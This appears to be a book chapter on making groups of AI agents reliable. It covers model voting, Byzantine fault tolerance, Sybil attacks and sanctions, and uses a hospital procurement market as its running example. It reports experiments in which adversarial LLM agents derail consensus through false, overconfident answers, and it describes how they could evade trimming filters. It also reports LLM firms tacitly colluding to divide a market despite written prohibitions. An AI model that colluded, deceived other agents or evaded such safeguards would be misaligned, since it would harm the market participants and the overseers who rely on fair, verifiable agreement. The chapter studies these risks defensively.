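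Studies disagree on whether better models make better voting partners. Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. The first study counted failures on the same software tests, whereas the second measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. A buyer who wants a diverse panel should therefore measure overlap on the kind of task the panel will do. Neither study covers the newest models.

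### When one model beats the vote

The strongest pair that Nogueira and colleagues tested was correct 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap in a test of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

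For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, so the vote discarded many correct answers. Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, which gave that option enough votes to win. Unequal ability probably contributed too, since the weakest model was right only 57.7% of the time and its vote counted as much as Gemini's.

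The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models and scored well above their average of about 75%, so it is useful to someone who does not know which model is best. If the hospital has a few hundred past orders with known outcomes, it can test the models on those first and may find one that makes the vote unnecessary.

### Voting at every step of a long task

In the methods described so far, each version produces a complete answer before the vote. In a long task, it can be better to vote after every small step, before an error affects the next step. An agent that makes one mistake per hundred steps has almost no chance of completing a thousand steps without error.

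*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, called a language model separately for each vote on a move. The model received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

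For each move, MAKER collected answers until one led every other by k votes. If k is 3, an answer can win by 3 to 0, 4 to 1 or 5 to 2. Suppose the right answer has probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, which is the worst case. Then:

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The reason is that switching every vote in a sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead produces a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The new sequence has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so its probability is ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ times that of the original. This holds for every such sequence, so the total probability of a wrong result is also ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ times that of a right result.

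If the model is right 99% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely. The required lead therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 90% chance of finishing without an error, the lead must be 2 votes for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 5 for a billion.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Its error rate was well below 1%, so k = 3 was enough, and MAKER completed all the moves without an error. One step took 18 rounds, but most needed only the first three votes, so the cost was roughly three times that of a single attempt at each step.

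Repeated votes from one model can also share errors. To limit this, MAKER discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format and asked the model again. Answers above a certain length were wrong about 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The result depends on favourable conditions. The model received the correct strategy, the task was already divided into tiny steps, and each step had one right answer that software could match exactly. Most importantly, the right answer had to be the model's most likely answer at every step. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin the whole task.

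Pushkin and Abbé (2026) report in *LEAD* that OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most steps of Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces change places along a line. In the larger puzzles, however, it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps. Requiring more votes on those steps can make a wrong answer more likely to win. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the right answer's chance of winning to 23%, and a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%.

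The remedy applies when the first votes on a step disagree. The model works out several moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the system uses these longer attempts to vote on the current step. This let o4-mini solve puzzles with up to 13 pieces a side, whereas it had failed beyond 11 when working on each step in isolation. However, if the first votes all agree on a wrong move, the system accepts it without looking ahead. The hard steps differed from model to model, so votes from several models might catch such cases.

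### Answers that a voter can compare

A hospital could apply step-level voting to the parts of an order that have one right answer, such as reading the delivery date, checking a licence number against a register and adding up an invoice. The versions should only propose answers, and the software should act once, after the vote. Otherwise, the hospital may end up with three orders for the same gowns.

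Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text. Patel and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, group answers whose numbers are close, and count each group as one candidate. This correctly groups "$5M" with "$5,000,000". It might also group "deliver by 2 March" with "deliver by 3 March", so an agent should extract dates and prices into fixed fields before the vote. Some tasks, such as choosing between two suitable suppliers, have several good answers, so a split vote doesn't necessarily mean that any answer is wrong. Nogueira and colleagues left out six problems for this reason.

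When wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If 40% of the voters give the correct total for an invoice and the rest each give a different wrong total, the correct total still has the most votes. Multiple-choice questions lack this protection, as the Colombian law test showed.

Versions can be useful even without a majority. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The hospital could likewise hold a payment when two agents read an invoice differently. This fail-safe behaviour works unless both versions make the same mistake.

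Voting cannot repair an unclear specification. If an order form gives the date only as 02/03, three well-built agents may all choose the wrong reading. Writing "2 March" on the form removes the ambiguity. Disagreement between versions can help find such ambiguities, because it shows which parts of a specification people or models read differently.

The hospital can choose different models for agents it runs itself. It has much less control when it asks three outside agents whether a steriliser is reliable, because it usually cannot see which models they use. Agents from three companies may all call the same model. Majority voting also gives no protection if most of the agents have agreed to lie.

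## Agreement when some agents are malicious

A majority vote settles a question only if every agent counts the same votes. A malicious agent can prevent this by sending "yes" to one agent and "no" to another, so that honest agents apply the same rule but reach different results. Honest agents therefore need a way to agree on what each agent said before they can rely on a vote.

### The Byzantine generals problem

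Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described this difficulty through a story about an army camped around a city. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, who compare what they received. A solution has to meet two conditions, whatever the traitors do:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
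- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

In the gown market, suppose a supplier has one batch of 2,000 gowns and tells two hospitals, A and B, which of them will get it. The hospitals then tell each other what the supplier said. One of the three agents is lying, and the other two do not know which one it is.

| Who lies | A hears from the supplier | A hears from B | B hears from the supplier | B hears from A |
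|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital B | "A gets it" | "It told me B" | "A gets it" | "It told me A" |
| Hospital A | "B gets it" | "It told me B" | "B gets it" | "It told me A" |
| The supplier | "A gets it" | "It told me B" | "B gets it" | "It told me A" |

If hospital B is lying, the supplier is honest and hospital A must act on the supplier's word. If A is lying, B must do the same. But if the supplier is lying, each hospital receives exactly the messages it would receive if the other hospital were lying. Neither can tell which of the other two is lying, so both believe the supplier and expect the same gowns. Lamport and colleagues warned that informal arguments like this are often misleading, but a rigorous proof confirms this one.

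### How many malicious agents a group can tolerate

Adding a third hospital solves the problem. The supplier sends its message to all three, each hospital passes on what it heard to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three reports it has. If the supplier is honest and one hospital lies, each honest hospital still has two true reports out of three. If the supplier is the liar, all three hospitals are honest, so they end up with the same three reports and reach the same result. They also need a default, such as "nobody gets the gowns", in case there is no majority.

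In general, N agents can be sure of reaching agreement despite B malicious ones only if

N ≥ 3B + 1

Tolerating one malicious agent therefore takes four agents, tolerating two takes seven, and tolerating three takes ten. Lamport and colleagues derived the larger cases from the case of three agents. Suppose some method allowed six agents to tolerate two liars. Three firms could then run two agents each. One dishonest firm would control only two agents, so the method would let three firms tolerate one liar, which is impossible. The same bound applies to approximate agreement, where the generals only have to attack within, say, ten minutes of each other.

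For larger groups, the solution repeats the relaying step, so that agents also pass on the reports they received from one another. The number of messages needed for one order grows quickly, from 9 among four agents to 156 among seven and 3,609 among ten.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions about communication:

- The network delivers every message unaltered.
- The recipient of a message knows who sent it.
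- An agent can tell when another has failed to send an expected message, which requires a limit on how long messages take.
- Every agent can send messages directly to every other. Sparser networks must meet extra conditions.

The bound also assumes a fixed list of N agents, which an open market does not have.

### What signatures change

Three agents cannot tolerate a liar because hospital B can misquote the supplier. Digital signatures prevent this because B cannot forge the supplier's signature on a message promising it the gowns. If the supplier signs contradictory promises, the hospitals discover the contradiction when they exchange the signed messages, and both can fall back on the default. Lamport and colleagues showed that with signed messages, agreement is possible with any number of traitors.

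A signature identifies the sender to the recipient and also lets the recipient prove to others what the sender wrote, by forwarding the signed message. Without a signature, hospital A may be certain that a message came from the supplier but still be unable to prove its contents to B.

The method still requires agents to know when no more messages will arrive. On the internet, an agent that has not answered may be malicious, or its message may be slow. When agents cannot tell these apart, the bound of 3B + 1 applies even if they sign every message.

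### A protocol for unreliable networks

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a protocol for networks that may delay, lose or reorder messages. It uses 3f + 1 copies of a service and keeps them consistent when up to f of them are malicious. With n copies in total, the service must be able to continue after hearing from only n − f, since the other f may have failed. But the silent copies may be honest and slow, in which case f of the copies that answered may be lying. The n − 2f honest answers must still outnumber the f false ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

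In the gown market, four organisations could each keep a copy of the book that records which hospital has reserved which gowns, so that the hospitals would not have to trust any single operator. One copy acts as the primary and proposes the order of entries. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) describes a simplified version of the protocol, which works as follows with four copies.

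1. A hospital sends a signed request to the primary.
2. The primary gives the request the next number in the book, say 57, and sends it to the other copies.
3. Each of the others checks the signatures and makes sure that it has not already accepted a different request as number 57. It then tells all the copies that it accepts this one.
4. Once a copy knows that three copies, including the primary, support the same request, it announces that it is ready to commit.
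5. Once a copy has three matching announcements, it enters the reservation, after all those with lower numbers, and replies to the hospital. The hospital accepts the result when two copies report the same one, because at least one of them must be honest.

A group large enough to make a decision is called a quorum. Here it has 2f + 1 members, and any two quorums must overlap:

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

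Of these f + 1 shared members, at most f are malicious, so at least one is honest. With four copies, any two groups of three share at least two members. A malicious primary therefore cannot get one quorum to give number 57 to hospital A and another to give it to hospital B, because an honest copy would have to accept both requests.

If the primary stops responding, or a copy proves that the primary sent contradictory proposals, the other copies replace it. The new primary then has to find out which requests the old one had settled. Each copy must support its report with signed messages from a quorum, because the majority can be wrong. As many as 2f copies might report the wrong request, f because they are malicious and f because the old primary misled them.

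Slow messages can delay this protocol but cannot make honest copies disagree, which means that its liveness depends on timing but its safety does not. Castro and Liskov used the protocol to build a file system that ran only 3% slower than the standard version without copies. They assumed that the copies fail independently, and recommended different software, passwords and administrators for each. A common-mode failure in two of the four copies would exceed the one fault that the group can tolerate.

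### Language models that try to agree by talking

These protocols run as fixed code, but *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language-model agents could reach agreement through discussion. Each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 started with a random number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer any number. In every round, each agent sent a number and a short justification to all the others, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or timed out after 50 rounds. It counted as valid consensus if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

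With no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs reached valid consensus. Most of the others timed out, so the agents mainly lost liveness and rarely settled on a corrupted value. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. In these runs, warning the agents that some participants might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

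Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one made the success rate collapse, again mainly through stalling. The malicious agents were weaker than the Byzantine model allows, since they had to send the same message to everyone and could not block messages or forge identities.

Without malicious agents, a short program could solve the task in one round by having every agent send its number and then adopt the smallest. The success rate was therefore low because these models improvised a procedure poorly, not because the task was hard. Designers can avoid much of the problem by letting models propose values and using code to reach agreement.

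### Trimming extreme values

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) combined the two approaches. A simple filter removed the B smallest and B largest proposals from what each honest agent saw, and the agent then chose its own number.

Suppose seven hospitals' agents have to agree on a standard delivery time for gowns, in days. Two of the agents are malicious and propose 0 and 50. The proposals, in order, are:

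0, 10, 12, 12, 13, 14, 50

Removing the two lowest and two highest of the seven proposals leaves 12, 12 and 13. Their average is about 12.3, while the average of all seven is about 15.9, which is higher than any honest agent proposed. This filter does not require identifying the malicious agents, but it also discards the honest proposals of 10 and 14.

A malicious proposal can survive the filter only if it lies within the range of the honest ones. If it survives, the filter has removed two proposals at least as low and two at least as high. Only one other agent is malicious, so each of those pairs includes at least one honest proposal.

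Anand and Pappas tested the filter with 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B and a varying number of malicious agents, some of which pushed the numbers up while others pushed them down. Without the filter, the honest agents often failed to agree even when N was at least 3B + 1. With two malicious agents, between 0% and 80% of runs succeeded without the filter, depending on the model's randomness setting, and all runs succeeded with it. Across the main experiment, the filter raised the rate of agreement to about 100%.

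A user rarely knows how many agents are malicious, so Anand and Pappas also tried a filter that always removed the six highest and six lowest proposals. It produced agreement in every run with zero, two or four malicious agents. When no agents were malicious, the filter raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from giving the models fewer and more similar numbers to choose from.

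The filter even worked when there were more malicious agents than the bound permits. This is consistent with the theory, because above the bound some adversary can prevent agreement, but not every adversary will. The malicious agents in these tests had no information about the filter and pushed toward extreme values, which it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary that stays within the range of the honest agents' values could evade it.

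In the delivery example, the two malicious agents could both propose 14 to one hospital and 10 to another. After trimming, the first hospital would be left with 12, 13 and 14, and the second with 10, 12 and 12. The classical theory guarantees that honest agents still converge, but only if they calculate their next proposals with a suitable fixed rule. The guarantee doesn't cover a language model that picks its next number freely.

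The benefit of trimming also depends on which agents can communicate with each other. When Anand and Pappas tested a network in which some agents had no direct link to each other, trimming added little because the agents usually agreed without it.

### A test with a stronger model

Both studies used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so their success rates are a poor guide to what the strongest current models would do. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun et al., 2026) included a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, but the agents in that study answered questions instead of choosing an arbitrary number.

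Four honest agents running on this model worked on competition mathematics problems alongside three adversaries, which sent wrong answers and claimed complete confidence in them. The honest agents solved every problem before communicating, but their accuracy fell to 10% when the group then weighted each answer by its sender's stated confidence.

Lee and colleagues proposed a method in which each agent scores every answer it receives, discards up to three that score lower than its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. With this method, the honest agents were 93% accurate after six rounds. A bad rule for combining answers can still mislead stronger models, and even with this better rule they did slightly worse than they had alone.

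The method worked with three adversaries among seven agents, although the Byzantine bound requires at least ten agents for that many adversaries. A capable agent can check answers to mathematics problems, whereas in the number game 12 is no more correct than 13. The protection therefore depends on the agents' judgement, and Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent could reject correct answers from others. The method also takes more computation, since seven agents need 91 model calls for six rounds on one question, compared with seven calls if each agent answers once.

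### One party posing as many

All the methods that rely on a limit on B assume that different identities belong to different parties. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave its name to attacks that violate this assumption, in which one party forges several identities. Someone who communicates with strangers over a network sees their identities but cannot directly observe who is behind them.

Suppose one of the malicious parties in the delivery example registers another agent. No honest agent has changed, but N is now 8 and B is 3, for which the bound demands ten agents. If all three malicious agents propose 50, the proposals are:

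10, 12, 12, 13, 14, 50, 50, 50

Removing two from each end leaves 12, 13, 14 and 50, which average about 22 days. Removing three from each end would exclude the 50s but could not guarantee agreement. If three honest agents favour 12 and two favour 14, the malicious agents can propose 12 to the first group and 14 to the second. After trimming, the first group sees only 12s and the second only 14s, so neither has a reason to move. With two malicious agents among seven, the agents that favour 14 would still have a 12 left after trimming and could move toward it.

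Agreement is guaranteed only if the honest agents outnumber the malicious ones by more than two to one. In a market with 1,000 honest agents, an attacker needs only 500 false identities to break that guarantee.

Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. Two strangers can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two costly computing puzzles at once. This kind of test has several weaknesses:

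- **Unequal resources.** A company with a hundred times the computing power of the smallest participant can pass as a hundred participants.
- **Tests at different times.** An attacker can pass one test, free the computer and use it for the next, creating any number of identities. The market would have to test everyone at the same moment.
- **Vouching.** If a newcomer needs five existing members to vouch for it, an attacker with five identities can admit as many more as it likes.

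Checking whether a newcomer has an unusual skill would not work either, because one party can copy a capable agent. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) says that duplicating an agent's capabilities costs almost nothing, and that methods for proving someone is a unique person do not transfer to agents, which have no body to tie an identity to.

The most common proposal is to have a trusted authority certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of published papers on the subject either suggested certification or offered no solution. Certification works only if the authority can ensure that nobody obtains two certificates, and *Clear Human Web* (2026) notes that it is hard to establish one authority that users everywhere trust. A market's governance rules can instead bind each agent's identity to its principal.

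### How many parties are behind the agents

Identities can far outnumber the parties controlling them, as they did on Moltbook. The security company Wiz calculated in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) that the site had an average of 88 registered agents per human owner. Nothing limited how fast a user could register more. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Wiz researcher Gal Nagli had directed one agent to register a million users. The site listed about 1.6 million agents that week, so if Nagli's registrations were still in the total, one person accounted for more than half of it.

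The number of owners is uncertain too. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 owner accounts on the social network X, of which 30.9% had no followers and may have been disposable. It also found that 31% of 22,020 early agents belonged to groups of agents with nearly identical names, including one group of 167. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one of several signs of coordination, such as identical posts, in 13.7% of 27,270 agents. In the largest case, the same text appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names. Such signs do not prove common control, since separate users may copy the same template. A more careful operator would also leave fewer of them.

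A public blockchain registry of agents shows a similar concentration. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), ten of the 394 digital wallets held 51.4% of the 10,000 agents. Counting wallets is an imperfect way to count parties, because one person can own several wallets and a wallet may register agents on behalf of others. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes an account that received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

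Running many agents becomes a problem when a procedure gives each identity one vote. Doing so is not an attack in itself, and a hospital might have good reasons to use fifty.

### Agreeing on a falsehood, or on a sentence

Even with a reliable list of participants, Byzantine agreement ensures only that honest agents use the same information. Lamport and colleagues pointed out that a faulty source can supply meaningless values, which the honest participants will all accept. If a steriliser falsely tells every hospital that a batch is sterile, the hospitals can follow the protocol correctly and still all accept the claim. They need separate evidence, such as a laboratory test, and a way to agree on what that evidence was.

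Free text is as hard to agree on as it is to vote on, because agreement protocols require exact matches. The copies in Castro and Liskov's protocol compare digests, which are short codes calculated from a message. Changing even one character of the message changes the code, so "Delivery by 4 March" and "The gowns will arrive no later than 4 March" would count as different answers even though they mean the same thing.

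Agents could group answers by meaning, as Patel and colleagues did for voting, but a loose test of equivalence can cause new disagreements. If agents treat delivery dates one day apart as equivalent, 3 March matches both 2 March and 4 March, but 2 March does not match 4 March. An agent that starts grouping from 2 March may then find a different majority from one that starts from 4 March, even if both have the same list of answers.

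A safer procedure is for one agent to draft the exact text and for the others to accept or reject it. The protocol then only has to establish whether enough agents accepted the same text. The drafting agent may be malicious, so the others must check what the text means before they accept it.

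## Governance rules, sanctions and identity

Agreement protocols can establish what a supplier promised, but they give it no reason to keep the promise. Governance rules are meant to address this through regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation makes violations impossible, usually by routing agents' messages through software that blocks forbidden ones. Enforcement leaves agents able to break a rule, but detects violations and penalizes the violators.

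The gown market needs both prevention and sanctions. It can reject any bid that arrives after the deadline, but it cannot prevent a late delivery, because software cannot force a supplier to finish the gowns on time. A mediator can block a wrong message, but it can make up for a missing action only if it can perform that action itself, so most broken promises call for a sanction.

### One controller for each agent

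In *Law-Governed Interaction*, Minsky and Ungureanu designed a way to mediate messages in groups whose members have little reason to trust each other. Each agent gets a controller, a trusted program that handles all its messages to and from the group. Every controller holds the same set of rules, called the law, and keeps a record of facts about its agent, such as its role. The agent cannot edit this record.

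When the hospital's agent sends a message, its controller works out what the law prescribes, given the hospital's record. The controller may forward, change or drop the message and update the record. Each forwarded message carries a digest of the law. The recipient's controller accepts the message only if this digest matches that of its own law, and then applies the law to the message.

Their main example limits the load on a database, and the same law could protect the market's matchmaker from floods of queries. A regulator gives each buyer a budget of queries. The buyer's controller subtracts one for each query it forwards and blocks further queries when the budget reaches zero. An extension deals with hoarding by having the controller return the unused budget to the regulator if the buyer sends no query for ten seconds. The buyer cannot refuse, because the controller holds the budget.

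The law's ruling on an event depends only on that event and the record of the agent concerned, so enforcement capacity can grow with the group. Minsky and Ungureanu estimate that one central coordinator would become overloaded at about 500 messages per second, while n controllers could handle about 500n if traffic were evenly spread. This design suits a rule such as a daily limit on each buyer's announcements. It is a poor fit for a circuit breaker, which halts all trading after a sharp price move, because that rule depends on what everyone is doing. The controllers can enforce such a rule by sending messages through a coordinator, but that brings the bottleneck back.

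A controller on the agent's own machine adds only about 2% to the time a message takes to cross the internet, but the agent's owner could tamper with it, so this protects mainly against accidental violations. If owners may be malicious, a trusted authority has to certify the controllers and run them on other machines, and a message can then take about three times as long as an unregulated one.

### Electronic institutions and XMLaw

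An electronic institution governs an agent throughout its time in a market. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) presented software that can run any institution written in their specification language. Each institution divides activity into scenes, each with its own protocol, roles and limits on the number of agents in each role. In their example, traders first enter a meeting room. When enough of them want to trade the same good, a manager opens a trading room, where they become buyers and sellers. The software filters out messages that do not fit the current state of a scene. It also tracks obligations that carry over between scenes, so a supplier that wins a contract in one scene could owe a delivery notice in another.

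XMLaw, the rule language that Gatti and colleagues combined with replication, borrowed the idea of scenes. *Enhancing the Environment with a Law-Governed Service for Monitoring and Enforcing Behavior* (Paes, Carvalho and colleagues, 2007) describes XMLaw's other elements. A protocol lists the states of a scene and the messages that move it from one state to the next. Norms are obligations, permissions and prohibitions that agents gain and lose as events occur. Constraints are pieces of code that check a message or an agent's situation. Clocks signal that a period has elapsed, and actions run code that can, for example, charge a bank account.

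These elements work together in a supply-chain example, where a buyer has permission to send each supplier a limited number of price requests per day. An action counts the requests, a constraint compares the count with the limit, and a clock resets the count the next day.

A gown supplier's bid could pass through such a mediator as follows.

1. The supplier's agent bids €4.10 per gown, with delivery by 4 March. Its communication software sends the bid to the mediator instead of the hospital.
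2. The mediator checks the protocol. A clock started when the hospital announced the task. Once it reaches the bidding deadline, the scene moves to a state in which the mediator blocks bids.
3. The mediator checks the norms. The supplier gained permission to bid by showing a licence for medical textiles, and it would have lost that permission if it owed an unpaid penalty.
4. A constraint checks that the bid contains a price and a delivery date no later than 4 March. If any check fails, the mediator drops the bid and applies whatever consequence the rules specify.
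5. The hospital's agent receives the bid and later sends an award, also through the mediator. The award places the supplier under an obligation to deliver and starts a clock that runs until the end of 4 March.
6. If confirmation of delivery arrives first, the obligation ends and the clock stops. If the clock runs out first, the mediator records a violation. An action takes €400 from the supplier's deposit, and a prohibition keeps the supplier out of new rounds until it has settled with the hospital.

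Similar rules can bind the buyer. In an example from *Domain engineering to ensure flexibility on interaction laws of multi-agent systems*, by Carvalho, Paes and colleagues, placing an order obliges the buyer to pay, and the supplier delivers only to a buyer under that obligation. A supplier worried that buyers won't pay can add an action that collects part of the price immediately.

The sixth step is weak because the mediator relies on the hospital to confirm that the gowns arrived. If the hospital withholds its confirmation, the mediator will punish an honest supplier. The market could require the confirmation from the delivery company instead, but then everyone would have to trust that company.

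### What a sanction does, and who imposes it

A fine can compensate the hospital, and expulsion protects later buyers. *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) also lists lower reputation, loss of an authorisation and a change of role as possible sanctions. It distinguishes what the violator has to do from what others gain the authority to do.

Their example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. If nobody accepts the current price, the auctioneer must announce a lower one within a set number of seconds. If the auctioneer misses the deadline, the system may announce the lower price itself and reduce the auctioneer's public reputation. The auctioneer must also pay a fine by a second deadline. Paying it extinguishes the violation, which otherwise becomes irrecoverable. Unlike the gown market's mediator, the system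 can perform the missing action itself.

An agent assigned to punish others may fail to do so. A further rule can oblige it to act, but it may break that rule too, and rules cannot be added indefinitely. Fornara and Colombetti therefore assign the indispensable sanctions to the system itself, which can only follow its specification. This requires every participant to act through that system.

### When a penalty deters

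Suppose a supplier can gain G by delivering unsterile gowns. The market catches it with probability p and imposes a penalty S. If honesty brings no extra gain, cheating is worth G − pS on average, so the penalty deters a supplier that cares only about profit when

pS > G

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) applies essentially the same condition to companies that collude. If a company gains 100 from colluding and the probability of detection is 0.2, the penalty must exceed 500. Doubling the detection probability would halve the penalty required.

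Mistaken punishments raise the penalty needed to deter cheating. If the market also punishes honest suppliers with probability f, an honest supplier loses fS per order on average, and the condition becomes (p − f)S > G. If f is 0.05, the penalty must exceed about 667, and an honest supplier can expect to lose about 33 per order, which may lead some to leave.

The calculation also assumes that the supplier stays to pay the penalty. If it can abandon its name and register again for 50, it never loses more than 50. The expected loss from cheating is then 0.2 × 50 = 10, against a gain of 100. Raising the penalty to 5,000 would not deter it. Perfect detection would not deter it either, because a certain loss of 50 is still smaller than the gain.

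To deter such a supplier, the market has to make leaving more expensive for it. The market could hold a deposit of more than 500 from the start. Reputation can also deter the supplier if buyers pay more to suppliers with good records. If a good record adds 30 to the profit on each of the next 20 orders, losing it costs the supplier 600, which is enough. Reputation does not deter a supplier that already plans to leave after one last order, because it would not earn that future profit anyway.

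### The cost of cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed what happens when anyone can change names for free. In each round of their model, a large population of players meets in random pairs. Two players who cooperate receive 1 each, and two who cheat receive nothing. If only one cheats, that player receives 2 and the other loses 1. A share α of the players leaves after every round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the history of every name.

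When names are permanent, players can cooperate fully by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could all refuse to cooperate after any offence, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation across the whole market.

A more robust solution makes newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway in order to become established. Starting again under a new name then costs something. Friedman and Resnick proved that when mistakes are rare but unavoidable and the population is large, no equilibrium does substantially better. The best average payoff per round is about

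1 − α / (2 − α)

If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. If they stay for 50 rounds, the payoff is about 0.99. Distrust of newcomers therefore lowers payoffs most in markets with high turnover, and honest newcomers bear the loss.

In the gown market, a new supplier might have to accept lower prices or deliver before being paid. In this model, lower prices are better than small trial orders because a low price transfers money from the newcomer to the buyer, whereas a small order prevents trade that both could have profited from.

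An explicit entry fee can replace these dues, but a fee large enough to deter a big manufacturer may shut out a small workshop. Friedman and Resnick preferred an intermediary that verifies each participant's identity and issues each person only one permanent identifier per market. Participants could still use other names, but everyone would distrust those names. The intermediary can sign an identifier without reading it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so it need not learn which name belongs to whom. It might still guess if a new name appears soon after somebody requests one.

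Their model assumes that every name's history is accurate. Real ratings are less reliable, partly because people may hesitate to criticise someone who can criticise them in return. Ratings are also hard to transfer between companies. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that a company should not act on another company's trust score if it cannot assess the score itself. Sending the evidence with the score would help, but could expose private records.

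### Binding an agent to its principal

Excluding an agent has little effect if its principal can create another, so a market needs a record of which principal each agent acts for. This record also makes a Sybil attack harder, since the market can count principals instead of agents.

A verifiable credential, which is a statement about its holder signed by an issuer, can provide the link. A licensing body might state that the firm with a certain public key may sterilise medical textiles until December. The firm can then sign a credential for its agent. When the agent bids, it presents both credentials and proves that it holds the private key matching the public key in its own credential. The hospital checks the signatures, the expiry dates and whether either issuer has revoked its credential. Revocation protects only those who check an up-to-date list, but credentials that expire within hours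 limit the damage when someone relies on an outdated list or checks none.

Credentials can also limit what an agent may do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that each delegation should only narrow the authority it passes on. An agent may do only what every unexpired link in the chain of delegations allows. If the hospital lets its purchasing agent spend up to €10,000 on gowns, and that agent tells a second one that it may spend €20,000, the second agent's limit is still €10,000, even if someone takes it over.

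By late 2026, the general technology was more settled than its use for agents. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, adopted version 2.0 of its verifiable credentials standard in May 2025, along with a format for revocation lists. Bhatia and Neuman describe three efforts aimed at agents:

- Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent in early 2026. This open standard ties an agent's purchase to a person's authorisation, including the amount, the merchant and the period in which the agent may buy.
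- The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, began work on trusted interactions with agents.
- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a demonstration project on identifying agents, delegating authority to them and logging what they do.

Deployment of agent identity schemes has begun in payments, as with Mastercard's Agent Pay. Outside such schemes, a hospital, for example, has no generally accepted way to establish who is behind an unfamiliar agent. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards as a gap.

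Where nobody is in charge, several kinds of organisation could issue credentials. Company registers can confirm that a firm exists, licensing bodies can confirm what it is allowed to do, and banks can confirm that it has an account. Each buyer would decide which issuers to accept. A firm that buyers exclude under one credential could return with one from another issuer, unless both contain the same company number. It could also set up a new company. The deterrence condition then depends on the money and time needed to set up that company and obtain new licences, which in some places may amount to less than the gain from cheating.

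### Testing rules and sanctions on language models

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether sanctions could stop language-model agents from dividing a market. Two simulated companies repeatedly chose how much to make of each of two products, and prices fell as total output rose. Earlier research had found that language models in this position often specialise, each leaving one product to the other, even though they cannot communicate.

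The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the companies maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also prohibited collusion. In the third, software looked for signs of market division in the public data and penalised offenders in published steps, starting with a warning, then a fine and finally suspension. Companies could regain good standing. They received a notice of their status every round, but the software never altered their decisions.

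A score from 0 to 4 measured how much more specialised and concentrated the market was than the standard economic model of competing companies predicts. It averaged 3.1 without rules and 1.8 with sanctions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% with sanctions. The written prohibition brought no reliable improvement.

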